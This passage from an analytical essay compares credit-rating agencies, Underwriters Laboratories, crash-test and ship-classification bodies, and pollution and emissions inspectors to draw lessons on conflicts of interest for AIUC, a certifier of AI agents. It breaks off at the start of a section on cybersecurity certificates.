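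Business Standard reports that Indian agencies point to firewalls between the two businesses. They also had firewalls during the study, when separate subsidiaries sold the consulting and CRISIL had a policy that commercial relationships wouldn't influence its analysts. The bias appeared anyway, which suggests that an AI certifier would need more than a separate insurance department.

American agencies have offered an even riskier service: telling a company what rating it would get after a change such as a merger. The analysts who give this advice may later decide the real rating. Fitch's chief executive said in 2001 that after promising a company AAA, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards". Fitch began selling the service the following year. AIUC's gap analysis is less of a commitment because it tells vendors what they still lack, but a vendor that has fixed everything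 on the list will expect to pass.

Insurance could create a stronger conflict than consulting did in India, because a vendor needs AIUC's certificate to get the insurance, whereas a company could buy consulting whatever its grade. But AIUC's profit commission would fall after large claims, while consulting fees don't fall when a client defaults. The Indian results therefore apply most directly to the AIUC income that claims can't reduce.

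### When reputation is enough

Rating agencies reply that inflated grades would destroy their business. An analyst reported in 2007 that S&P considered reputation more important than revenue. *Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) gives this argument credible theoretical support, describing a market in which issuers pay and reputation still keeps ratings sound. As in Strausz's model of bribes, the agency has too much future income to lose.

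Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, showed that this works only if the agency earns enough from something other than complex products. Suppose an agency makes $100 million a year from ordinary corporate bonds and $10 million from CDOs. It would be foolish to risk the $100 million by inflating CDO ratings to keep the $10 million. If CDOs bring in $300 million instead, and strict ratings would send that business to a rival, the agency is far more tempted to inflate them. AIUC is closer to the second case, because AI agents are its whole business. Schellman and BSI have other audit work to protect, so a scandal over AIUC-1 could cost them much more than they earn in AIUC-1 fees.

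Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) added investors who take ratings at face value. In their model, agencies inflate ratings more when there are more of these investors, and competition makes matters worse because issuers can shop around for better ratings. AIUC's customers sell to both kinds of buyer. A bank may read the full report and question the results, while a small business is likely to see only the badge. The bank's scrutiny protects the small business only if both rely on the same certificate and the bank's complaints lead AIUC to tighten it.

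VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* argues that even an agency that cares deeply about its reputation may produce poor ratings. To look well informed, it may play down its own analysts' findings when they contradict what everyone already believes. An AI certifier could face the same pressure if its tests found a serious flaw in a popular agent that had caused no known harm.

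### What changed after 2008

Reforms after the financial crisis restricted some conflicts but left issuers paying for their ratings. In 2009 the American securities regulator, the SEC, barred agencies from rating products they had helped to design. The rule is hard to enforce, because an agency that explains why a CDO falls short of AAA has also told the bank how to fix it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. In 2015, years after investors had lost their money, S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle a government lawsuit alleging that its business with banks had influenced its ratings.

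Rating agencies kept their side businesses, and in 2014 Moody's earned $2.4 billion from ratings and $1.1 billion from other services, some of them sold to companies it also rated. Auditors faced much tighter limits on such business after Enron, and those limits seem to be working, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. In VoxEU's *Possible bias in ratings when rating agencies perform consulting services*, Baghai and Becker propose at least making companies disclose what they pay agencies for other services, as they already do for their auditors. But the bias they found in India came after such disclosures had become compulsory, so disclosure clearly does not fully prevent bias.

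Supervision may have done more than competition to limit inflated ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share. It also found that regulatory pressure weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

The issuer-pays model still has defenders. Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the ratings weren't worthless, but it doesn't answer Griffin and Tang's complaint, because an agency can rank securities correctly and still rate them all too high. Investors who are allowed to buy only AAA bonds need the ratings themselves to be accurate,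 as well as the ranking.

A more recent paper, *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (Basten and Kartasheva, 2025), also favors private graders. It found that A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than American regulators' capital rules did, and that A.M. Best's scrutiny led insurers to make lasting improvements in how they managed the risk. Replacing a private certifier with a government test would therefore not automatically make certification stricter.

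### How AI certificates differ

Rating agencies lost no money directly when a bond they had rated defaulted. AIUC's profit commission gives it something to lose, though the mortgage and bond insurers had much more at stake and still relaxed their standards.

Bond defaults are also easier to see than the failures of AI agents. A missed payment has a date and usually becomes public, so researchers could show that some ratings were too high. When an AI agent leaks a customer's data or promises a refund it shouldn't, the vendor may settle the matter privately. But bonds can take ten or twenty years to mature, while a busy agent handles thousands of conversations in a week. If vendors had to report failures to AIUC, it could discover its mistakes much sooner than Moody's could.

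Governments had written ratings into law. Banks and insurers needed less capital if they held highly rated securities, and many funds could buy nothing else. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, note that such rules could give ratings a large effect on markets even if the ratings contained no information. The rules also spread the damage from inflated ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission observed that financial institutions would have had to hold more capital against mortgage securities if the ratings on them had not been inflated.

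AIUC-1 depends on buyers and insurers choosing to trust it, so AIUC has to keep persuading them that the certificate is credible. That pressure would weaken if large companies began to require the certificate from every supplier without reading the report behind it, because vendors would then need it even if nobody trusted it.

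## Testing bodies that insurers founded

When Labenz compared AIUC to the rating agencies, Kvist instead cited Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as a precedent. UL's circled mark appears on billions of electrical goods and other products. Trout, Dattani and Kvist add the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Insurers funded both organizations, and both have probably saved many lives. But neither is an insurance company, and UL has operated without insurers' money for more than a century. Insurers also started ship classification, which has a worse record.

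### Who paid for Underwriters Laboratories

William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector for an association of Boston fire insurers, urged the association to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but his employer turned him down. The Chicago World's Fair of 1893 had miles of untried wiring running through buildings of plaster and jute, and fire insurers considered refusing to cover it. They brought Merrill in to inspect the fair and wrote the policies partly because of his inspections, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories.

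In 1894 Merrill opened a testing bureau above a Chicago fire station, with backing from fire insurers and some makers of electrical equipment. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began contributing, and in 1895 the bureau ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The National Board later gave much more support, which allowed UL to build a proper laboratory. In 1906 UL introduced labels for individual products, and its inspectors visited factories to check that the goods matched the sample the laboratory had tested.

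Manufacturers' fees then replaced the insurers' money. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) dates the financial split to 1917, while *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* puts it in 1916, 22 years after the founding. Merrill wanted UL to look independent and complained about press notices implying that the National Board still paid for much of its work. The insurers had their own reasons for keeping a distance, and an official of the National Board worried that lawsuits over UL's decisions would drag them in.

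UL appears never to have sold insurance or taken a share of losses. Its charter allowed it to test appliances and to contract with manufacturers about recommending those appliances to insurers. UL Solutions, the part of UL that now does the testing, buys its own insurance from Zurich, Travelers and a Lloyd's syndicate, among others, according to its memorandum (UL Solutions, 2026).

This considerably weakens the comparison with AIUC. If the early UL approved a dangerous lamp socket, the fire insurers paid for the fires. UL paid nothing, though the insurers could have cut its budget. They lost that leverage once manufacturers were paying UL. UL is therefore poor evidence that a profit commission keeps a certifier strict.

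UL is better evidence that a certifier can depend on manufacturers' fees and still reject products. Manufacturers paid whether they passed or failed, and in the early decades only about half of the products passed. UL took pride in not acting as a consultant on the ones that failed. Merrill also had councils of outside experts, many of them prominent insurance underwriters, review and approve UL's findings, and a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938. Insurers therefore still had a say in what UL approved, even though they no longer funded it. These details come from UL's own history, which may be biased in its favor. AIUC could copy the arrangement by giving its carriers a vote on each certificate.

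Even when insurers' influence works, it can miss harms that their policies don't cover. UL's first official report, in March 1894, concerned a type of asbestos paper, which Merrill judged fireproof but unsuitable as an electrical insulator. UL and the fire insurers went on to help popularize asbestos in homes and schools. Asbestos saved people from fires but later proved deadly to those who inhaled it. Fire policies don't pay for lung disease, so the insurers couldn't detect this harm from their claims. An insurer that covers an AI agent's data leaks and mistaken refunds would be just as slow to notice a harm outside its policies.

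### Labels on faulty circuit breakers

A circuit breaker has to carry its rated current and cut the power within a set time if someone overloads the wiring. UL's calibration tests check both. Federal Pacific Electric sold Stab-Lok breakers with UL's label for use in American homes. Reliance Electric bought the company in 1979, and in June 1980 it told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal regulator, that many of the breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements. CPSC (1983) confirmed that they failed some of the calibration tests.

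Federal Pacific had apparently cheated to get UL's approval for its circuit breakers. Reliance wrote in a 1982 financial filing that Federal Pacific had obtained the approval through "deceptive and improper practices", according to Legal Reader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018). A New Jersey court also found that Federal Pacific had committed fraud in testing and labelling the breakers, according to InspectAPedia's *Hazardous FPE Stab Lok Circuit Breakers and Panels* (2024).

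It is less clear how dangerous the breakers were. Reliance argued that they tripped reliably at most overload levels, and that where they failed to trip, the current was too low to heat household wiring dangerously. CPSC said it had too little data to accept or refute this. It closed the investigation because getting the data would have cost several million dollars out of an annual budget of $34 million. In 2011 it added a note explaining that it had never ruled on whether the breakers were safe.

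UL seems to have withdrawn its approval, but the evidence is thin. According to *Federal Pacific Electric Stab-Lok Historic Dates*, a timeline on an internet forum, Reliance acknowledged in its 1982 accounts that Federal Pacific had "lost their UL listing". The timeline doesn't date the withdrawal or mention any warning from UL to householders. Withdrawing approval would have done nothing about the breakers already installed in homes.

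UL inspected factories because a manufacturer could submit a good sample and then ship something worse. Even so, Federal Pacific's new owner, not UL, reported the problem to the regulator. An AI vendor could just as easily submit one version of its agent and run a less restricted one. AIUC has one advantage over UL because it could pose as an ordinary customer and test the live agent without notice. A vendor that hosts its own agent can also repair or switch off every copy at once.

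### UL as a listed company

UL is now three organizations. UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit, controls a second nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, which writes standards. The second nonprofit controls UL Solutions, which is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and sells testing, certification, software and advice. The group already bundles assurance services, although none of the three organizations sells insurance.

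The standards body also profits when the certifier does well. UL Standards & Engagement (2024) received $1.03 billion from selling shares in UL Solutions at the company's stock market debut in April 2024. A later sale, in December 2025, raised $948 million before expenses and left the standards body with 94.3 percent of the votes, according to UL Solutions' *Prospectus Supplement* (2025). Nonprofit control should protect UL Solutions from shareholders who want quick profits, but owning so much of a testing company gives a standards body a financial reason to write standards that require a lot of testing.

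Merrill refused to advise manufacturers of failed products, but UL Solutions now has a large advisory business. About 65 percent of its global and strategic accounts also bought software or advice in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and its growth plan includes selling more services to existing customers. The company warns investors that a conflict between certification and advice could harm its accreditations or reputation, as CapEdge records. It can separate the two where it has to, and UL Solutions' *UL Schemes and Certification Bodies* says it cannot provide consulting to customers of several medical-device certification programmes.

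UL Solutions is large enough to have some protection that AIUC lacks. It had revenue of about $3.1 billion in 2025 from more than 80,000 customers, an average of roughly $39,000 each. Losing an average customer would hardly matter, while a scandal over the UL mark could damage the whole business. In Strausz's model of bribes, a certifier in this position will usually stay honest.

UL Solutions now certifies AI too, under its UL 3115 requirements, which came out in October 2025. In March, UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates, for a Qcells system that manages energy in data centers and Omniconn's platform for running smart buildings. The company also offers training, advice and verification of marketing claims alongside the certificate (UL Solutions, *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*).

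Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), the customer pays for the assessment, and UL alone decides which requirements apply. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance check every year. Yearly checks are infrequent for AI software, and AIUC's quarterly tests suit it better. But UL's customers must also report every change to the product, and an unreported change invalidates the certificate. They must tell UL if they learn that the product could be a substantial hazard, and keep a record of complaints that UL can inspect. The weakness is that UL depends on customers to report honestly, and Federal Pacific is unlikely to have done so.

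UL's contract limits its liability for a mistaken AI assessment to the fees and expenses the customer paid. The strictness of its AI certificate therefore depends on UL's concern for its reputation, much as with credit ratings.

### Crash tests that carmakers don't buy

Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which chooses the cars it tests and grades them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. A carmaker can't buy a better grade or quietly drop out after a bad result. The first test, in 1995, simulated a collision between two identical cars, each travelling at just under 40 miles an hour, with 40 percent of their widths overlapping.

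Carmakers responded by changing their designs. In 2012 IIHS introduced a harder frontal test on the driver's side, with an overlap of only 25 percent. About 10 percent of the first cars tested were rated good and 40 percent poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*. Virtually every car tested later was rated good. In the side test, the share of good ratings rose from about a third in the first two years to 78 percent, Automotive Fleet reported. IIHS then made the side test more severe in 2021, and in 2022 it extended the original frontal test to back-seat passengers. A certifier that depends on vendors' fees would find it much harder to toughen its tests, because each tougher test makes some paying customers fail.

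Cars designed to pass a test might be no safer on the road, so researchers compared ratings with real deaths. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated cars, though not for every group of vehicles. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* examined the harder frontal test. It found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12 percent less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. For side crashes the difference was 70 percent, according to Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011), even though the comparison covered only cars with side airbags.

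IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The researchers compared death rates in good-rated and lower-rated cars, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. The estimate is probably too high, because it credits IIHS with the entire rise, and new technology and government rules would have made some cars safer anyway. It also comes from the organization that ran the tests. Even if the tests caused only a tenth of the improvement, they saved about 4,800 lives. Insurers gave IIHS $600 million over those years, which would be about $124,000 per life saved, not counting what carmakers spent on stronger cars.

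Trout (2026), who works for AIUC, slightly overstates what crash ratings achieved. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* lists them among the insurers' contributions to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, but IIHS began its crash tests in 1995, so the ratings can explain very little of that fall. Trout's explanation of why insurers fund safety research is stronger. A company that pays for such research bears the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit, whereas an insurer that covers much of the market gains from safety improvements across all of it.

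AI insurers could pay for an equivalent of IIHS. A laboratory could open an account with a popular customer-service agent, attack it and publish a grade without the vendor having to apply. The laboratory couldn't see the code, logs or permissions that AIUC's auditors examine, and some vendors' terms of use might forbid the attacks. Outside tests would therefore miss some faults, but the vendor would have no say over who ran them or whether the results were published.

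### Ships that changed inspectors

Classification societies write rules for building and maintaining ships, inspect ships against them and issue a certificate of class. The practice grew out of marine insurance, because underwriters needed to know which ships were sound. In Norway, insurance societies drew up common rules, which led to the founding of Det Norske Veritas in 1864.

Shipowners now choose and pay their classification society. An owner who doesn't want to make the repairs one society demands can try another, which people in shipping call class-hopping.

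The *Erika*, a 25-year-old tanker under the Maltese flag, broke apart off western France in December 1999 and polluted the coast. Four societies had classed it at different times, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake*. No single society had therefore followed the ship throughout its life, though that doesn't prove its owners were avoiding repairs. The last society, RINA of Italy, had certified it privately for the owner and officially on behalf of Malta. Experts appointed by the French courts concluded that serious corrosion inside the ballast tanks had made the loss inevitable, according to ITIC's *Erika*.

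RINA said it had acted correctly and attributed the loss to cracking of the hull. But MarineLink reported that RINA had not gathered information on eight sister ships, all of which had suffered structural problems. AI agents built on the same model are like sister ships, so when one fails badly, the certifier should look at the others straight away.

In the first three months of 2000, RINA withdrew class from 22 ships, including six oil tankers, after new internal checks, according to MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000). That so many ships lost class suggests RINA had been too lenient before. The withdrawals also show that a certifier may drop paying customers once its reputation is in serious trouble.

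An official at the shipping firm Marinav blamed the practice of letting shipowners choose their own inspectors. He told MarineLink that owners could press classification societies for "flexible" treatment in return for their business, and that societies let owners switch between them without finishing repairs. He wanted insurers to choose the inspectors, since insurers pay the claims. That would have restored the underwriters' original role, but shipowners still choose and pay the societies.

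Governments made bigger changes. The European Parliament's *Maritime safety* (2001) describes a deal that bars shipowners and shipbuilders from controlling a classification society. According to another European Parliament summary, societies that inspect ships for governments must give information about a ship's condition to the authorities that inspect foreign vessels in port. They must also share records when a ship moves to another society, so that owners can't avoid repairs by switching. This second duty would suit AI certification well. If a rival to AIUC appears, each certifier could require applicants to hand over their earlier test results, including failures.

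Courts disagreed about whether societies should pay for the damage. The tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002, and Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had classed it. In January 2008 a US court dismissed the claim because it accepted that an international convention on oil pollution covered societies as service providers. At about the same time, a Paris court held RINA partly responsible for the *Erika*, according to ITIC's *Challenges Facing Classification Societies*. Both were early rulings in long disputes. Whether a society had to pay damages far larger than its inspection fee could therefore depend on which country's courts heard the case.

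### Which of them AIUC resembles

| Body | Founders | Who pays | Who picks the product | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL until about 1916 | Merrill, with fire insurers and some manufacturers | Insurers and manufacturers | Manufacturers | Fire insurers and property owners |
| UL Solutions | The nonprofit UL | Manufacturers | Manufacturers | Manufacturers, their insurers and users |
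| IIHS | Car insurers | Car insurers | IIHS | Car insurers and crash victims |
| Ship classification societies | Often marine underwriters | Shipowners | Shipowners | Shipowners, their insurers and coastal communities; a society if a court holds it liable |
| AIUC | Entrepreneurs with venture capital | Vendors | Vendors | Carriers, buyers and injured people; AIUC through a smaller profit commission |

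AIUC most resembles a ship classification society. Both write the rules, inspect against them and issue a certificate that insurers use, and in both cases the inspected party pays. An AI vendor can't yet shop around for an AIUC-1 certificate, because only AIUC issues it, but the vendor can already choose its auditor. Of these bodies, AIUC least resembles IIHS, which has the best evidence of saving lives.

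None of the three has anything like AIUC's profit commission. If the commission is large enough, it could make AIUC more careful than a society like RINA, which had no share in insurers' profits to lose when the *Erika* broke up. UL and IIHS never tried such a commission, so carriers and buyers can't judge from their success whether AIUC's will work.

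## Inspectors paid by the firms they inspect

IIHS chooses which cars to crash and takes no money from their makers, so we can't tell from its record which form of independence matters more. Studies of pollution inspectors offer better evidence. In India, researchers changed who chose and paid the inspectors of several hundred factories, then measured the factories' pollution. In New York and Chile, economists studied how car inspectors behave when drivers can easily go to a rival.

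### How factories in Gujarat bought clean reports

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and send the results to the state regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. This happened even though the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row,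 and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers hired engineering colleges to repeat the measurements without warning. Auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for particles in smoke, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59 percent of readings over the limit and only 19 percent in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal.

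The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, probably because auditors who hadn't measured anything wrote down a number just under the limit, even for clean plants. So some factories that had controlled their pollution well got no credit for it. Honest AI vendors should care about lax auditing for the same reason.

### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

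- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the auditor's readings, typically about 10 days later. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

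False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to roughly 5 percent. Auditors still reported more plants just under the particle limit than there really were, so the new system didn't end false reporting.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared reports from the same firm, those for plants in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pollutant within its limit. The same firms reported more honestly when their income no longer depended on pleasing the client, so the new system did not get its result simply by attracting better auditors.

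About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. At plants that discharge without further treatment, a drop of that size in one common measure of water pollution would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had a history of violations.

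Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or ordered their power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports led plants to clean up where they expected the regulator to act on the reports.

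Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the cost excludes some of what factories spent on reducing pollution.

### Which change did the work

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether paying auditors from a central pool would have worked by itself, although people tend to propose that remedy for issuer-pays models.

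Pay for accuracy seems to have had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when that pay began. No similar jump appeared at the other plants, which makes it less likely that some other change at that time was the cause. Rechecks seem to have had an effect too. Near the end of the experiment the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system, and auditors whose work had recently been rechecked in this way reported more accurately at other plants under that system.

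Higher pay alone is a weak explanation. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings, but the fee rose by only 21,000. On average, an auditor that had been inventing readings would have earned more by taking the raise and continuing to invent them.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories can still choose their auditor, rechecks do little, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. If nobody rechecks, a well-paid auditor can take a bribe or hand part of its fee back to the client. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. This reasoning is convincing but untested. Rechecks look like the hardest of the four parts to leave out, because nobody could have paid auditors for accuracy without them. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started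 to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

### Drivers who can choose their inspector

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and sets the price of the test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere between 2007 and 2010. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars more readily. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from those years to see whether competition made garages more lenient.

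Each additional rival station within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age, mileage and neighborhood. About 7 percent of cars failed, so roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had a larger effect than later ones.

Bennett and colleagues found good evidence that this small correlation came from manipulated tests. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets several indicators that need many miles of driving to recover, and a car fails if too many are unset. Cars from 2000 or earlier could have two unset indicators, while newer cars could have only one, which makes this manipulation harder. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had practically no effect on the newer ones, so a small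 change in the test rules was apparently enough to remove the effect of competition.

Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, had no customers to lose and did not pass more cars when rivals were nearby. New stations without competition were stricter than established ones, but their pass rates rose much faster with each additional rival. By these estimates, new stations were the more lenient group once five or more rivals were nearby. A start-up that enters a crowded market for AI certificates would face similar pressure.

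A tougher standard may not help if inspectors can get around it. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

The New York effect may be small because most garages there already faced plenty of competition. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area and about half of the areas have only one. It covers more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a new firm entered, the existing firm's pass rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, it rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, so the firm rejected about half as many polluting cars. The increase was largest where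 there had been a monopoly, and it began about six months before the rival opened, presumably because existing firms wanted a reputation for easy tests before the rival arrived.

Air pollution rose by about 20 percent near the markets that gained a competitor, but traffic accidents did not increase. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many inspection firms, and also found virtually no effect. Drivers there could already find a lenient garage, so another one made little difference.

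The Gujarat experiment changed both who chose the inspector and who paid. In Chile, drivers pay the inspection firm whether or not it has a rival, but firms without one rejected far more cars. Taking away the customer's choice of inspector can therefore make inspections stricter even if the customer still pays. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single firm, or assigning drivers to firms and charging them to switch.

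AIUC is the only issuer of AIUC-1 certificates, but its position is less secure than that of a Chilean car inspector with a monopoly, because Chilean drivers must have their cars inspected, while an AI vendor can go without a certificate or buy a different kind of assurance.

### Testers with something else to sell

Most New York garages that test emissions also repair cars. According to Bennett and colleagues, servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a year. The garage typically kept about half of that as gross margin, or $1,100, which is at least 40 times the price of the test. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return the next year, so a garage that tested strictly risked losing service and repair work worth much more than the test.

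A failed test can also bring in repair work immediately, which might tempt a garage to be too strict. Bennett and colleagues think the incentive to be lenient is stronger, because the driver can have the car retested elsewhere and can get a one-year waiver after spending $450 on repairs. An AI certifier that sells insurance lacks even this incentive to be strict, because refusing certification brings in no insurance business.

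Selling other services doesn't affect every tester in the same way. In *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, Pierce and Toffel (2013) analyzed millions of emissions tests and found that particular combinations of services, and particular forms of governance, can reduce the conflict of interest. They point to customer loyalty, reputation, differences in how much government sanctions hurt a firm, standardized procedures and internal monitoring. A company with many branches, for example, might enforce the same procedure everywhere because a scandal at one branch would damage the others. The findings don't establish that testers that sell other services generally pass more cars, or that belonging to a larger organization always makes a tester stricter.

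The wider evidence is less favorable to bundling. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel review research on financial auditors, regulatory inspectors and factory monitors. They conclude that monitors tend to be more lenient when they can sell the client other services. Monitors are also more lenient when they face more competition, when the client pays them directly, when they have worked with the client for a long time, and when they have less training. The Indian rating agencies that sold consulting fit this pattern. A bundled AI certifier could still be an exception, but it should have to prove that with claims data or independent retests.

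### Breast implants that passed on paper

Inspectors can also miss a danger because they check only what the client shows them. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants used in many countries. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, assessed PIP's quality system and the design file for its implants. European rules required this assessment before the implants could be sold, and PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland to do it. The certificate did not mean that TÜV Rheinland had tested the implants coming off the production line.

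The design file specified a medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. It hid the material before inspections and kept false records. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went out of business, and in 2013 a French court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

Because PIP was insolvent, injured women sought compensation from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued for €40,000, arguing that TÜV Rheinland would have noticed that PIP was using the wrong silicone if it had read the company's delivery notes and invoices. TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times in about ten years and announced every visit.

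In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later.

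French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon ruled against the company in 2013, an appeal court reversed the ruling in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent. Women with the same implants and certificate could therefore have very different chances of compensation depending on where they sued.

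PIP's liability insurance with Allianz covered only harm that occurred in France. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that the EU treaty's ban on nationality discrimination did not prevent this limit. Buyers should likewise check which countries an AI vendor's insurance covers.

The PIP case is weak evidence that fees corrupt certifiers, because PIP went to great trouble to deceive its certifier. It is much better evidence against relying on announced visits and the client's own documents. The European Union applied the same lesson in its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

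### Rechecking AI agents

An AI insurer could copy the Gujarat rechecks at much lower cost. The engineering colleges had to send people to each factory, whereas a second laboratory could run 1,000 attacks on a customer-service agent overnight. If AIUC reported that 2 percent of a certain kind of attack succeed when the true rate was 5 percent, the laboratory should see about 50 successes instead of 20, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If the laboratory rechecked a random fifth of certified agents, and AIUC's pay depended on how closely the two sets of results matched, AIUC would have a reason to report accurately long before any claims arrived.

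Rechecking an audit is a weaker test of the certifier's honesty when the subject is an AI agent, since an agent can change overnight. In Gujarat, a gap of 10 days between the audit and the recheck did little harm because factories change slowly. With an AI agent, a mismatch after 10 days could mean that the certifier misreported the result or that the vendor had since changed the agent.

Keeping a copy of the tested agent would solve much of this problem. The second laboratory could run the same attacks on the saved copy and on the live version customers use. If the saved copy does much worse than AIUC reported, AIUC's testing is at fault. If the saved copy does well and the live version does badly, the vendor has made its product less safe since the test. Saving a copy is harder when the agent depends on another company's model, because that company may change or retire it. The vendor would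 at least have to record which version of the model it used.

The laboratory should test the live agent through an ordinary customer account, so that the vendor can't substitute a safer agent. Bennett and colleagues cite a case in Atlanta in which testers passed 1,400 faulty cars in five months by connecting the test equipment to a clean car in their place.

Vendors also choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. AIUC could solve this separate problem without waiting for a law. It already accredits the auditors, so it could assign them to vendors at random, collect the fees and pay auditors a flat rate that covers the work. Assignments of two or three years might work better than annual ones because auditors need time to learn a complicated product, and Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors. AIUC could also ask what vendors pay for audits now. A price well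 below the cost of reading the code and logs would be a warning sign, as low audit prices were in Gujarat.

Someone also has to act on the results. The dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. No regulator enforces AIUC-1, but a carrier could raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy after a bad recheck, and a large buyer could reserve the right in its contract to switch the agent off.

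## Cybersecurity certificates

Since the 1990s, companies have bought certificates to reassure people about online privacy and security, so this market has a much longer record than AI assurance. Its certificates include SOC 2, which Kvist compared to AIUC-1, and a British one that comes with free insurance.

### SOC 2 and compliance software

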